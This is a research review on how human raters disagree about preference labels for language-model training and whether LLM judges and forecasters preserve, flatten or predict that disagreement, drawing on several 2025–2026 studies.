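The form of the rating task can matter as much as its wording. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers. The students scored each answer alone from 1 to 5 and, at a separate time, compared the two answers side by side. Each pair had two student raters, who judged it in both formats.

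The students agreed about as much overall in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for comparisons, but they disagreed about different items in each. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two raters were at least three points apart on a five-point scale. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 would mean that they were the same items. The size of the disagreement about an item in one format also correlated only weakly, at 0.2, with its size in the other.

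Two people with firm and opposite tastes should disagree whether they score answers separately or compare them directly. The low overlap between disagreements in the two formats is therefore evidence against the idea that most disagreement comes from stable differences between people. Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute the disagreement mainly to task design, but their experiment can't separate that effect from ordinary inconsistency, because no student did the same task twice. The choice implied by a student's separate scores matched that student's direct comparison 60% of the time, and two different students' direct comparisons matched 59% of the time, though the gap is larger after correcting for chance (0.50 against 0.40). The instructions were deliberately vague and never defined "quality", which left students a lot of room to change their approach between sessions.

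When small language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, disagreed with each other, the items were rarely the ones people found ambiguous, and the overlap stayed below 0.07. Nakamura and colleagues found that their models did disagree more on texts that divided people. Since the results conflict, disagreement between models probably isn't a dependable substitute for asking several people.

A forced choice can also make people appear to disagree when they don't. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not, with no limit on how many they could accept. Three people judged the three answers to each of the 107 prompts. The paper opens with the question of when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed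 Malaysia.

Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases. If the researchers had asked for a single winner, some of these people would have picked different answers and been recorded as disagreeing, even though each found the other's choice acceptable. This is the study's most useful finding for preference labels, because raters can split 60/40 between two answers without anyone objecting to either.

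Chua and colleagues put more weight on the finding that, for 79% of prompts, at least two of the three answers had majority support. They call the support that a single-winner label would discard "hidden consensus". But participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If every judgment were independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-supported answers. The 79% therefore shows that participants were easy to satisfy, not that they shared a view about particular answers. The answers may have been easier to accept because the models that wrote them sometimes drifted towards safe, hedged positions when the researchers wanted opposing ones.

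### What an AI label loses when it removes a disagreement

Raters can disagree for five reasons: they make mistakes, have no opinion, find the task unclear, have different tastes or hold conflicting values. Several of these can apply to one pair of answers, and the boundaries between them are blurry. When an AI label replaces a split among raters with one confident winner, the effects depend heavily on why the raters disagreed.

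Disagreement is easiest to handle when it comes from mistakes. If a rater accidentally clicks on the answer they like less, their label misleads the developer, and an AI label that doesn't reflect the misclick is an improvement. When some raters overlook a factual error, the majority may be wrong, and a capable AI labeller can do better than the vote by checking the facts.

When people have no opinion, removing their random clicks loses no information, but replacing those clicks with a confident label gives the policy a preference that no person expressed. For example, people have little reason to care which of two polite greetings a chatbot uses. If an AI labeller reliably picks the more cheerful one, the policy learns to prefer cheerful greetings, when a tie would have been more accurate. Constructed preferences are a harder case, because a person who wavers between calling an answer "balanced"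 and "evasive" is weighing two real considerations, and a confident label keeps only one.

Disagreement between raters can show that a prompt is ambiguous. "Is live music better?" could be about enjoyment or sound quality, and two raters who read it differently may not disagree about music at all. A label based on only one reading hides the ambiguity, and the policy learns to guess when it could have asked or covered both readings. The raters' instructions can also be unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Clearer instructions can remove this kind of disagreement without losing useful information, as they did for Nakamura and colleagues' coders, provided that the developer decides what the word should mean. An AI labeller given the same vague instructions will also settle on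 a meaning, but the developer may never notice which one.

When people disagree because their tastes differ, a single label leaves out the minority's preference. If 60% of people like long answers and the label always favours length, the other 40% get answers they like less. The loss is usually small for any one answer, and people can often fix it by asking for a shorter one, but it affects the same people every time.

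Removing disagreement does the most harm when the disagreement comes from conflicting values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes mental-health experts who rated AI answers differently because they held different clinical philosophies. If one expert scores an answer 1 and another scores it 5, an average of 3 reflects neither philosophy, and more careful rating wouldn't bring the scores closer. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 49% of young Malaysians supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race or religion. AI labels that always favoured one of these positions would bias training towards one side of a national dispute, and a user who asked about the subject might not know this.

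A developer with one label per pair can't tell which of the five sources affected it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that major public preference datasets either use a single rater per pair or merge several raters' verdicts into one. Collecting separate labels from several raters would show whether people disagree, and repeating questions would show whether each rater gives the same answer again. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repetition can't distinguish a firm taste from a firm moral conviction or a consistent misreading of the instructions, so a developer would also have to ask some raters for their reasons.

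## How LLM judges label questions that divide people

Some human disagreement belongs in a training label, but an AI labeller can preserve it only by treating divided questions differently from clear ones, for instance by declaring a tie. In the main experiment on whether models do this, Radharapu and colleagues found that models that call a question debatable when answering it themselves nearly always pick a winner when comparing two answers to it.

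### One model in four roles

The experiment used 905 questions from ten datasets in seven categories.

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | 100 that Llama 3.1 405B wrote and the researchers checked | Is live music more enjoyable than recorded music? |
| Controversies | 100 from the debate website ProCon, 100 from ConflictingQA | Were Adam and Eve real historical figures? |
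| Moral dilemmas | 43 stories from MoCa, 100 Reddit posts from Scruples | Should one patient accept paralysis to save four others from it? |
| Disputes over causes | 78 stories from MoCa | Did a father who arrived late at school cause his son's injury? |
| Ambiguous stories | 100 from αNLI | Which of two events better explains how a short story ends? |
| Open scientific problems | 84 from KUQ | Are there parallel universes? |
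| Social and cultural norms | 100 from Social Chemistry, 100 from NormAd | Is it rude to bite your nails in public? |

The 70% limit on the majority's share applies to the MoCa questions, which 25 people had answered, and the αNLI questions, which 100 had answered. At least ten people had voted on each Reddit post. The researchers chose the Social Chemistry norms using that dataset's labels for how much agreement to expect. For the other five datasets, they either judged for themselves that people would disagree or relied on the judgment of the dataset's creators.

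The five models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 (70B and 8B) and Mistral 7B. When answering directly, a model gave its reasons and then a verdict of yes, no or something neutral such as "debatable".

To give the judges two answers to compare, the researchers had the same model write up to 100 words in favour of each side, while another copy of it checked that neither text conceded the argument. For the music question, the two texts were a case for concerts and a case for recordings. A pairwise judge read both and chose the better one or declared a tie. A pointwise judge scored each text separately from 1 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral. The judges' instructions came from a widely used evaluation prompt and covered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. Each judge gave its verdict three times.

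In the debate role, two copies of a model argued opposite sides over three rounds. They made their case in the first, replied to the other side in the second and wrote a conclusion in the third. A third copy read the transcript and named a winner or declared a tie. It judged each debate twice, with a different side listed first each time.

### Neutral answers and decisive verdicts

The contrast is sharpest on the ProCon questions, which cover political controversies such as US immigration policy. The models called 90–99% of these questions debatable when they answered directly, but declared a tie in only 0.3–18% of verdicts when they acted as pairwise judges.

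The other datasets mostly follow the same pattern. This table gives each model's neutrality rate averaged over all ten datasets, weighted equally.

| Model | Answering directly | Pairwise judging | Pointwise judging | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 6% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 11% | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 0.3% | 38% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 0.4% | 29% | 62% |
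| Mistral 7B | 88% | 13% | 33% | 38% |

Fewer than 1% of Llama 3.1 70B's pairwise verdicts on every dataset were ties. It labeled 94% of the questions about taste as debatable, but only two of its 300 verdicts on them were ties. A developer who used it to label pairs like the one about concerts and recordings would get a winner almost every time, even though the prompt explicitly allows a tie.

One exception is GPT-4o, which tied in 39% of its pairwise verdicts on the MoCa moral stories (50 of 129), the highest rate for any model on any dataset in this role, though the sample is small. Another is Mistral 7B, which tied in 27% of verdicts on taste and on the Reddit posts. On the ambiguous stories, four of the five models gave a neutral answer only 8–26% of the time even when asked directly, presumably because they treated one explanation as correct, so their rate of neutral answers could fall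 much less when they judged pairs.

### Why equal scores say little about disagreement

Pointwise judging seems to restore some neutrality, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku all of it. But the ties fall on different questions. Claude called 90% of the ProCon questions debatable and gave equal scores to the two sides in only 18% of cases. On the ambiguous stories, it called 17% debatable and gave equal scores about 80% of the time. If equal scores came from a sense that the question was open, these figures should rise and fall together. (Four row labels in the paper's results for the judges don't match its own chart, so some figures for single datasets are uncertain. The averages above don't depend on the labels, and the 80% holds approximately under either reading.)

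Radharapu and colleagues read the judges' explanations and concluded that the judges scored responses mainly on reasoning and presentation, and often gave equal scores when both sides were well argued. This explanation fits these results better than the idea that the judges recognized human disagreement.

The judges gave most texts high marks, so chance can also produce many of the ties. Suppose a judge gives a quarter of the texts a 7, half an 8 and a quarter a 9, regardless of what they argue. Two texts would then get the same score 37.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25²), close to the 29–38% that four of the five models averaged.

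When the scores did differ, the gap was usually small, averaging 1.13 points across most tasks and models. The researchers take this as a sign that the models can argue either side about equally well. Small gaps can still affect training because preference pairs built from scores, such as UltraFeedback's, leave out the size of the gap.

### Debate and the choice of judge

Debate had no consistent effect on the judges. Compared with ordinary pairwise judging, it barely changed Claude's neutrality rate but raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.4% to 62%.

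The researchers also had every model judge debates between copies of every other model. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie in 62–65% of its verdicts whoever was debating, and Claude did so in 8–11%. The other three judges' tie rates were almost as steady. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges stick to their initial stance regardless of the debaters. The tie rates support only part of this conclusion, because a judge could declare ties equally often in two sets of debates while favouring opposite sides in the remaining verdicts.

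Llama 3.1 8B's tie rate was about 60 percentage points higher when it judged debates than when it judged pairs. The two tasks were similar, but the debate judge read longer arguments under different instructions. This suggests that neutrality isn't a fixed trait of a model, so a developer can't assume that a labeller's tie rate under one prompt will carry over to another.

### When the prompt offers no neutral option

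The direct answers were so often neutral partly because of how the request was worded. Radharapu and colleagues asked GPT-4o the questions again without inviting a neutral verdict, then had it classify its own answers as neutral or as favouring one side. Across the nine datasets in this test, the average neutrality rate fell from 71% to roughly 40%. It fell only from 94% to 78% on ProCon, but from 85% to 31% on ConflictingQA and from 73% to 21% on the Reddit posts.

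One row of these results doesn't add up. For the MoCa moral stories, the paper gives rates of 83.72% with the neutral option and 30.23% without it, but a difference of 30.24 points instead of 53.49. The dataset has 43 stories, and 13 of 43 is 30.23% while 23 of 43 is 53.49%, so two numbers may simply have changed places. Either way, neutrality fell by at least 30 points. (The row for open scientific problems has a much smaller slip, with a difference of 49.02 where the two rates give 48.81.)

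This makes the contrast between answering and judging smaller, at least for GPT-4o. Its open answers were neutral roughly 40% of the time, while 11% of its verdicts as a pairwise judge were ties. That gap is still large, but it may reverse on the moral stories, where 39% of the verdicts were ties and, on one reading of the inconsistent row, 30% of the open answers were neutral.

It also suggests that the pairwise results were obtained under relatively favourable conditions, because those judges could declare a tie. Lee and colleagues' labelling prompt doesn't offer that option.

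### Comparing verdicts with human splits

For the four datasets with human counts, the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with how people had divided. They first turned each judge's three verdicts into a share by averaging them, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A judge that picks concerts twice and ties once therefore gives concerts a share of (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 83%.

They then measured the distance between the human and machine shares with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This measure builds on entropy, which expresses how uncertain an outcome is. If one of two options has share *p*, the entropy in bits is

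H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

It is 0 when everyone chooses the same option and 1 when the options are level. Let P be the human split, Q the judge's shares and M the average of the two. The divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)].

It is 0 when the two splits are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common, such as when all the people choose concerts and the judge always chooses recordings.

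Suppose people split 60/40 in favour of concerts, which gives an entropy of 0.971 bits. If the judge picks concerts all three times, its split is 100/0, with an entropy of 0. The average of the two splits is 80/20, with an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the divergence is 0.722 − 0.971/2, or about 0.24 bits. If the judge declares a tie every time, its split is 50/50, the average is 55/45, and the divergence is only about 0.007 bits.

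| The judge's three verdicts | Share for concerts | Divergence from a 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Concerts every time | 100% | 0.24 bits |
| Concerts twice, recordings once | 67% | 0.003 bits |
| A tie every time | 50% | 0.007 bits |
| Concerts once, recordings twice | 33% | 0.05 bits |
| Recordings every time | 0% | 0.40 bits |

Radharapu and colleagues found that pointwise judges came closer to the human split than pairwise judges in all three categories with human counts (moral dilemmas, disputes over causes and ambiguous stories). Judges with more consistent verdicts were further from the human split. The paper doesn't define the version of the measure it uses, so its values may not be on the same scale as those in the worked example.

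The direction of both results was almost inevitable. In most of the questions with human counts, the majority was at most 70%, and a judge that always ties diverges by no more than 0.03 bits from any such split. Each extra tie moves a judge towards 50/50, and so usually towards the human split. A pointwise judge would therefore look more human by this measure even if its equal scores were accidental.

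Three rounds are also too few to recognise a judge that reproduces the split. A judge that picks concerts with a probability of exactly 0.6 each time will, by chance, pick them in all three rounds about 22% of the time and in none of them about 6% of the time. Its divergence averages about 0.09 bits, more than ten times that of a judge that always ties, so the comparison favours ties over matching the split. With 100 rounds, the average would fall to about 0.002 bits.

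The human data are also limited, because raters in these datasets couldn't choose a neutral option. Some of the 60 who chose one side might have called the question debatable if they could have. A judge that declares a tie could then be closer to what people thought than the recorded split suggests, or further from it if most of them held firm opinions.

### Choosing a winner without taking a side

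The experiment shows that pairwise judges usually commit to one answer. Whether they were taking a side on the question is much less certain.

The researchers asked the judges which text was better, not which side was right. Someone marking two student essays on live music can give one a higher grade without having any view on concerts. If the case for concerts is specific and the case for recordings is vague, a judge that follows its instructions should choose the text that favors concerts, and it can still call the underlying question debatable without contradicting itself.

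In a side experiment, GPT-4o's verdicts depended strongly on the texts it compared. When single words such as "yes" and "no" replaced the 100-word arguments, it declared ties in 98% of pairwise verdicts on ProCon and 99% on taste, compared with 18% and 22% for the longer texts. People were just as divided about these questions as before, so the ties can't be a measure of human disagreement. GPT-4o's stated reason was that both answers were too short to be helpful, and when it scored the answers separately, it gave nearly all of them the lowest mark.

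Even so, the one-word answers revealed some of GPT-4o's opinions. It called a tie in only 32% of the disputes over causes and 7% of the ambiguous stories, where its direct answers had also been least neutral. With no arguments to compare, it must have chosen mostly based on the position itself.

Researchers could separate a judge's stance from its view of the writing by testing many versions of each argument and checking whether the same side keeps winning. Three verdicts on the same two texts aren't enough, because the judge may prefer the better-written text each time. The order of the texts may also affect the verdict. The researchers put the "yes" side first in half of the cases and second in the rest, which balances the effect of order on the average but doesn't show whether a particular verdict would change if the order were reversed.

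If judges choose the better-written text and each side is equally likely to have it, the labels will contain confident verdicts on contested questions but may not push the policy towards either side overall. The labels will push the policy towards one side if judges favour that side regardless of how well each text argues. Radharapu and colleagues give examples that suggest judges do this, such as defaulting to "no" on scientific questions with mixed evidence, but the examples don't establish how often it happens.

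The experiment also recorded each verdict only as a win, a loss or a tie, so the low tie rates don't prove that soft labels from these models would be equally one-sided. The risk of one-sided soft labels is greater when models reason before they decide, as these pairwise judges did, because Bai and colleagues found that reasoning first pushed the labeller's probabilities close to 0 or 1.

A tie is also not always the right label. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that developers may want a model to take a position on some divided questions, for example when the law differs between countries and the model should follow the local one. They also accept that people may disagree about which questions belong on the list. People are divided over whether Adam and Eve were historical figures, but many would say that the evidence favours one answer. A high tie rate on that question could mean that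 a model is failing to draw a conclusion it should draw.

### How a judge treats ordinary preference pairs

Pairs of short essays on opposite sides of a controversy are probably rare in preference data. In the datasets Zhang and colleagues studied, people more often disagreed about length, format or what a prompt was asking for. The researchers tested whether an LLM judge's labels reflect these disagreements, using the pairwise prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge declared a winner.

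| How people rated the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| They agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| They disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| They disagreed strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

"Agreed" here means that no rater preferred the answer the majority rejected, and "disagreed strongly" means that raters significantly preferred opposite answers.

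On MultiPref, the judge declared a winner as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. It declared far fewer winners when most people had called the answers equal, so it was able to call ties. The likeliest explanation is that it responds to how different the two answers are. Nearly identical answers look like a tie to both people and judges. People's preferences diverge on pairs that are easy to tell apart, such as a long answer and a short one, or an answer and a refusal. A judge that picks a winner whenever the answers differ noticeably will therefore treat these pairs the same way as pairs on which people agree.

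HelpSteer2 gives weaker support. The judge picked a winner about seven percentage points less often when people disagreed than when they agreed, so it may have registered some of the disagreement. But this difference disappeared for the pairs on which people disagreed strongly, where a tie would seem most appropriate.

Zhang and colleagues treat a tie as the ideal verdict whenever preferences are likely to diverge. That is too strict for many of these pairs, because a handful of raters can disagree even when most people prefer the same answer. The researchers also say that the judge promotes the majority's preference, but these figures record only whether the judge chose a winner, so they can't show whether the majority would have chosen the same one.

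### Refusals and requests for clarification

The judge more clearly favored one side when one answer complied with a dubious request and the other refused: it usually chose the one that complied. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs of this kind that people had disagreed about, all from prompts designed to test harmlessness. The judge preferred the complying answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%, and rated most of the rest as ties.

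When both answers refused, the style of refusal affected which one won. A refusal that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time against one that didn't. The win rate was 74% for refusals that proposed some other solution, 65% for those that criticised the user's request or values, and 22% for those that plainly stated that the model couldn't comply.

The paper doesn't compare the judge's win rates with the human shares for the same pairs, so these results don't show how far the judge departed from people. If 68% of people also preferred the complying answers, the judge's overall rate would match theirs, even though its individual verdicts would still hide the minority's view. The results do show that the labels could work against a developer who wants a cautious model. If the policy is to refuse whenever some users would consider an answer unsafe, a labeller that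 usually prefers compliance will mark many of the intended refusals as worse. A different labelling prompt might change this, such as Constitutional AI's instruction to choose the more harmless answer.

The researchers found a stronger tilt in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to score answers to real users' prompts. They read the 50 prompts whose answers seemed most likely to divide people. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. Another eight prompts were unclear. On six of these, a model asked the user to clarify instead of answering, and it lost in five.

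Another test used unclear prompts from the CocoNot dataset. A pointwise judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several possible readings of the request, and 6.94 to answers that asked the user which reading they meant. Zhang and colleagues call the first kind "Overton" responses, but these cover different interpretations of a request and don't necessarily present different opinions.

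Asking which reading the user meant and covering several readings can both be reasonable. Answering both readings of a short question may save the user time, but guessing would waste much more time when the request is for a long report. The averages don't show that the judge was wrong to prefer covering several readings, because people might prefer it too, and the two sets of answers may have differed in other ways, such as length. But a policy trained directly on these scores would get about 1.5 points more for covering every reading than for asking, so it would probably learn to ask less often.

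### Evidence from newer models

Radharapu and colleagues tested models that developers have long since replaced with far more capable ones. A limited search found no study that repeats their comparison between answering and judging on 2026 models, so it is unclear whether current labellers are just as decisive. Three recent papers study related questions.

In the largest study, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 LLM judges compared about 50,000 pairs of answers from 17 sources. On average, any two judges chose the same winner 74% of the time. On 23% of the pairs, at least a third of the judges that gave a definite verdict disagreed with the rest. A developer who uses only one of these judges would not see that disagreement.

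The judges also compared the answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity, correctness and detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed about 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. This figure excludes two judges with severe position bias and any judgments that changed when the order of the answers changed. In one pair about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the better answer because they weighted the qualities differently. All 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view on insight found the other more insightful.

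Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave to separate qualities by predicting its overall choices from its judgments of those qualities. The weights differed between judges but hardly changed between halves of the data. Two AI labellers can therefore each be consistent yet weigh the qualities differently, so the choice of labeller determines the labels on many contested pairs before training begins.

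The explanation doesn't cover every disagreement. When judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate and 66% on which had the more correct final answer. Some of what looks like a difference in taste is therefore a disagreement about facts, in which at least one judge is wrong. The researchers also asked seven people to rate 23 cases, nearly all chosen because the models disagreed. Like the judges, people agreed much more about the separate qualities than about the winner, but the sample is far too small to show how human disagreement works in general.

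*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that LLM judges match people less closely on more subjective criteria. Five judges, including Grok 4 and Mistral Large 3, and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. On answer quality, agreement between the models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66% as high. Because these percentages are relative to how much the people agreed with each other, greater human disagreement about subjective matters doesn't fully explain the drop.

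The evidence from *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), a study of legal texts, is more encouraging. Models answered questions about court opinions and dissents and could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say" instead of committing to either direction. Three people had answered the same questions. Every model chose the uncertain option least often when all three people agreed, more often when two agreed, and most often when each gave a different answer.

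Those models had to interpret a text, whereas a preference labeller compares the quality of two answers. People may also disagree about a court opinion because it is hard to understand, and a model can detect that difficulty without any information about how opinions divide. Still, the result makes it unlikely that models give decisive preference labels because they are completely unable to detect contested questions. Asking which answer is better may do little to prompt them to use that ability.

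## Whether models can predict how people will divide

A judge that picks the case for concerts every time might still estimate correctly, if someone asked, that 40 people in 100 would pick recordings. Predicting a division involves three abilities, and a model can have one without the others:

- **Recognising contested questions** means telling the music question apart from a restaurant bill that adds up or doesn't.
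- **Estimating the shares** means answering 60/40 and not 90/10 or 40/60.
- **Matching views to people** means predicting who is among the 40.

A model labeller only needs to recognise that people will disagree in order to declare a tie where the developer wants one. To give a soft label of 0.6, it must predict what share of people will prefer each answer. To record for whom an answer is better, it must predict which people hold which views.

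### Recognising contested questions

The most encouraging evidence comes from *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, which found that models reading court opinions chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often as human agreement fell. These models were also less decisive than pairwise judges. For seven of the ten models, the most common mismatch with an annotator was that the model chose the uncertain option while the annotator chose a side.

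However, the instructions allowed that option only for opinions with no relevant evidence or with evidence that pointed both ways. The models' answers therefore reflected how clearly a text pointed in one direction, but people can disagree even about a clear statement, such as "concerts are better than recordings".

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) collected preference ratings for 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two chatbot answers. About nine people rated both answers from 1 to 100. One group read the answers and another heard them as synthetic speech. GPT-4o also rated each pair ten times in each format. The human raters agreed more when GPT-4o's average ratings for the two answers were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.38 for text and 0.23 for speech. The same relationship held for models from two other companies. A single person's rating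 matched the full panel's winner on 76–78% of prompts where the gap between GPT-4o's ratings was widest. Where the gap was narrowest, it matched on 49–52%, which is about chance.

This is useful evidence that a clear AI rating tends to go with a clear human winner, but much weaker evidence that a narrow gap indicates division. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. If nine people all rate both answers at about 70, they agree, but the measure is close to zero because the answers hardly differ. It is also close to zero if five strongly prefer one answer and four the other. The researchers also excluded PRISM's deliberately controversial conversations and anything potentially offensive, so the study provides little evidence about conflicts over values.

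Two studies that compared models' forecasts or repeated labels with human labels found only a weak relationship. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict what proportion of annotators would give an item a particular label. Their five datasets covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion and the preference ratings in HelpSteer2.

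If a share *p* of people choose one of two options, the variance of their choices is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for a 60/40 split and 0.09 for 90/10. Ni and colleagues calculated this variance for the human labels and for the model's forecast, then correlated the two across items. This measure doesn't penalize a forecast of 40/60 for a 60/40 question, because both splits have the same variance. It therefore tests how well the model recognizes disagreement, whether or not the model knows which side is larger.

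On 1,000 random HelpSteer2 pairs, the correlation between predicted and measured disagreement averaged between 0.14 and 0.18, depending on how the models reasoned. The best result was 0.23, compared with 0.46 for hate speech. Even a perfect forecaster would score below 1, because a few raters give only a rough estimate of how divided people are. Still, a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation, so these forecasts would be a poor way to find contested preference pairs.

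Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, obtained similar figures for 2,000 Reddit comments and 28 emotion labels. Four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each comment 40 times. The entropy of those labels correlated with the entropy of labels from three to five people at between 0.20 and 0.24. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, reached 0.47 after training on human labels from the same collection. That training gave it a considerable advantage, but its higher correlation shows that the comments contain more information about human disagreement than the larger models' repeated labels reflected.

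The larger models did best on emotions that people express in obvious words. Across comments, how often the models chose "gratitude" correlated with how often people did at 0.59–0.76, compared with 0.10–0.15 for "approval". A model that relies on obvious words may miss disagreement over sarcasm or an ambiguous tone.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected an unusually large number of human judgments per item. For 50 open-ended prompts, they gathered 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs of answers. They tested 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges. The models' scores correlated less well with average human ratings where people disagreed most or considered the answers similarly good.

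The correlation would drop on contested items even if the models were no less accurate on them. Suppose a model's scores are typically wrong by half a point on a five-point scale. It can still rank answers whose human averages run from 1 to 5, but the same errors will scramble the order of answers that all average about 3. Answers with widely spread ratings tend to have averages near the middle, and pairs that divide people evenly have almost no average difference to predict. The test also compared the models' scores only with an average, so it doesn't show whether the models could have predicted the spread.

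### Estimating the shares

Ni and colleagues tested the models' estimates by measuring the average gap between the predicted and actual proportions of raters. If 60% of people prefer concerts and a model predicts 80%, the gap is 20 percentage points. Besides the random samples, they selected 200 divided items from each dataset. An item counted as divided if at least two raters dissented and the dissenters made up between a third and a half of the raters.

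Their 60 set-ups combined five model sizes, two ways of obtaining the shares, prompts with and without examples, and three kinds of reasoning. For the first two kinds, ordinary chat models trained with RLHF either answered straight away or wrote out their reasoning first (chain of thought). The third kind used reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. R1 learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, such as solutions to maths problems, and the model is rewarded for correct ones. The researchers matched each reasoning model with a chat model built on the same base.

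The table gives the HelpSteer2 results, averaged over model sizes, for the prompt that contained no examples and asked the model to state the share.

| Forecaster | Average error, random pairs | Average error, divided pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models answering straight away | 25 points | 27 points |
| Chat models with chain of thought | 25 points | 20 points |
| Reasoning models | 25 points | 24 points |
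| Small models trained on human labels | 27 points | 9–11 points |

Across all five datasets, chain of thought brought chat models closer to the human shares on divided items in 70% of comparisons. The reasoning models came closer than the chat models in only 18%, and forcing them to reason for longer rarely helped. On random items, the reasoning models came closer in 62% of comparisons, a significant difference according to the paper's table but not according to its text.

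The researchers read 40 hate-speech and emotion items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart made different forecasts. For 85% of these items, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered people with different backgrounds. Training on problems with a single correct answer could plausibly produce this tendency. But the smaller reasoning models learned by imitating R1's output, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the finding may not apply to other reasoning models or current ones.

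On the divided items, a rule that always answered "50%" would miss by at most 17 points, because the minority's share was always between a third and a half. All three groups of language models did worse than this on HelpSteer2, though the paper doesn't make the comparison. The rule has an unfair advantage because someone has already picked out the contested items, but that is exactly when a developer would want a model to add information about the shares.

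Ni and colleagues present the small models' success as evidence for the value of human labels. This is convincing for emotions, where the same comparison shows that the models also recognised contested items fairly well. On random HelpSteer2 pairs, however, the correlation between predicted and human variance was only 0.003 for one small model and 0.020 for the other, so they could hardly tell contested pairs from clear ones. The most likely explanation for their low error is that they predicted a nearly even split for most pairs.

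Adding five examples to the prompt made the estimated shares for HelpSteer2 less accurate in all 15 comparisons, on both random and divided pairs. Four of the five examples showed people agreeing, which may have led the models to predict too much agreement. Larger models generally estimated the shares better, but size helped more with predicting which label the majority would choose.

Developers can also try to correct a model's estimates afterwards. Inoshita and colleagues first used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (0 for identical distributions) to measure how far the models' emotion labels were from the human ones. The four models averaged between 0.45 and 0.59, and RoBERTa averaged 0.30. The researchers then learned a correction from four-fifths of the comments and tested it on the rest.

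Their most effective correction, isotonic regression, fits a curve for each emotion that converts how often the model chooses it into how often people usually do. For instance, if people choose "disapproval" about 40% of the time when a model chooses it 80% of the time, the correction replaces 80% with 40%. This reduced the divergence by 12% for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 14% for Llama 3.1 8B, but increased it slightly for Qwen3-8B.

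A correction like this can remove a systematic error, such as choosing "disapproval" too often, but it gives the same estimate for any two comments on which the model's answers were identical, even if one divides people and the other doesn't. It also needs human labels to learn from. Models often chose a different emotion from the one all the human raters chose, so missing disagreement explains only part of the gap. On comments where the raters were unanimous, the models' divergence was still between 0.31 and 0.56.

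### Matching views to people

The legal-philosophy study also tested whether models could predict the views of particular people. It used 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent that gave opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question. A model received the facts and the question, and had to predict one judge's answer without being told the judge's name.

When the models had no information about the judge, the input was the same for both sides of a case, so overall accuracy was 50% by design. The models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, probably because they had seen the rulings in training. The researchers then added a profile of 14 numbers, which models had produced from the judge's earlier opinions. One number, for example, described how far the judge favoured the text of a law over its purpose.

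The profile raised average accuracy to 61.7%, with individual models ranging from 51.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 71.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Accuracy for those who wrote dissents rose from 9% to 41%, while accuracy for those who wrote majority opinions fell from 91% to 83%. A profile that left out the conservative-liberal dimension still raised accuracy by about ten points, so the improvement didn't depend entirely on politics.

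So models can use a detailed description of someone's outlook to predict that person's answer to a new question, though they still got most dissenters wrong. In many cases, they seem to have relied more on the ruling they remembered than on the profile. Supreme Court judges also leave a long written record of their principles, whereas a developer usually has no comparable record of a rater or user. The test leaves open whether, without such a description, models could work out who prefers recordings.

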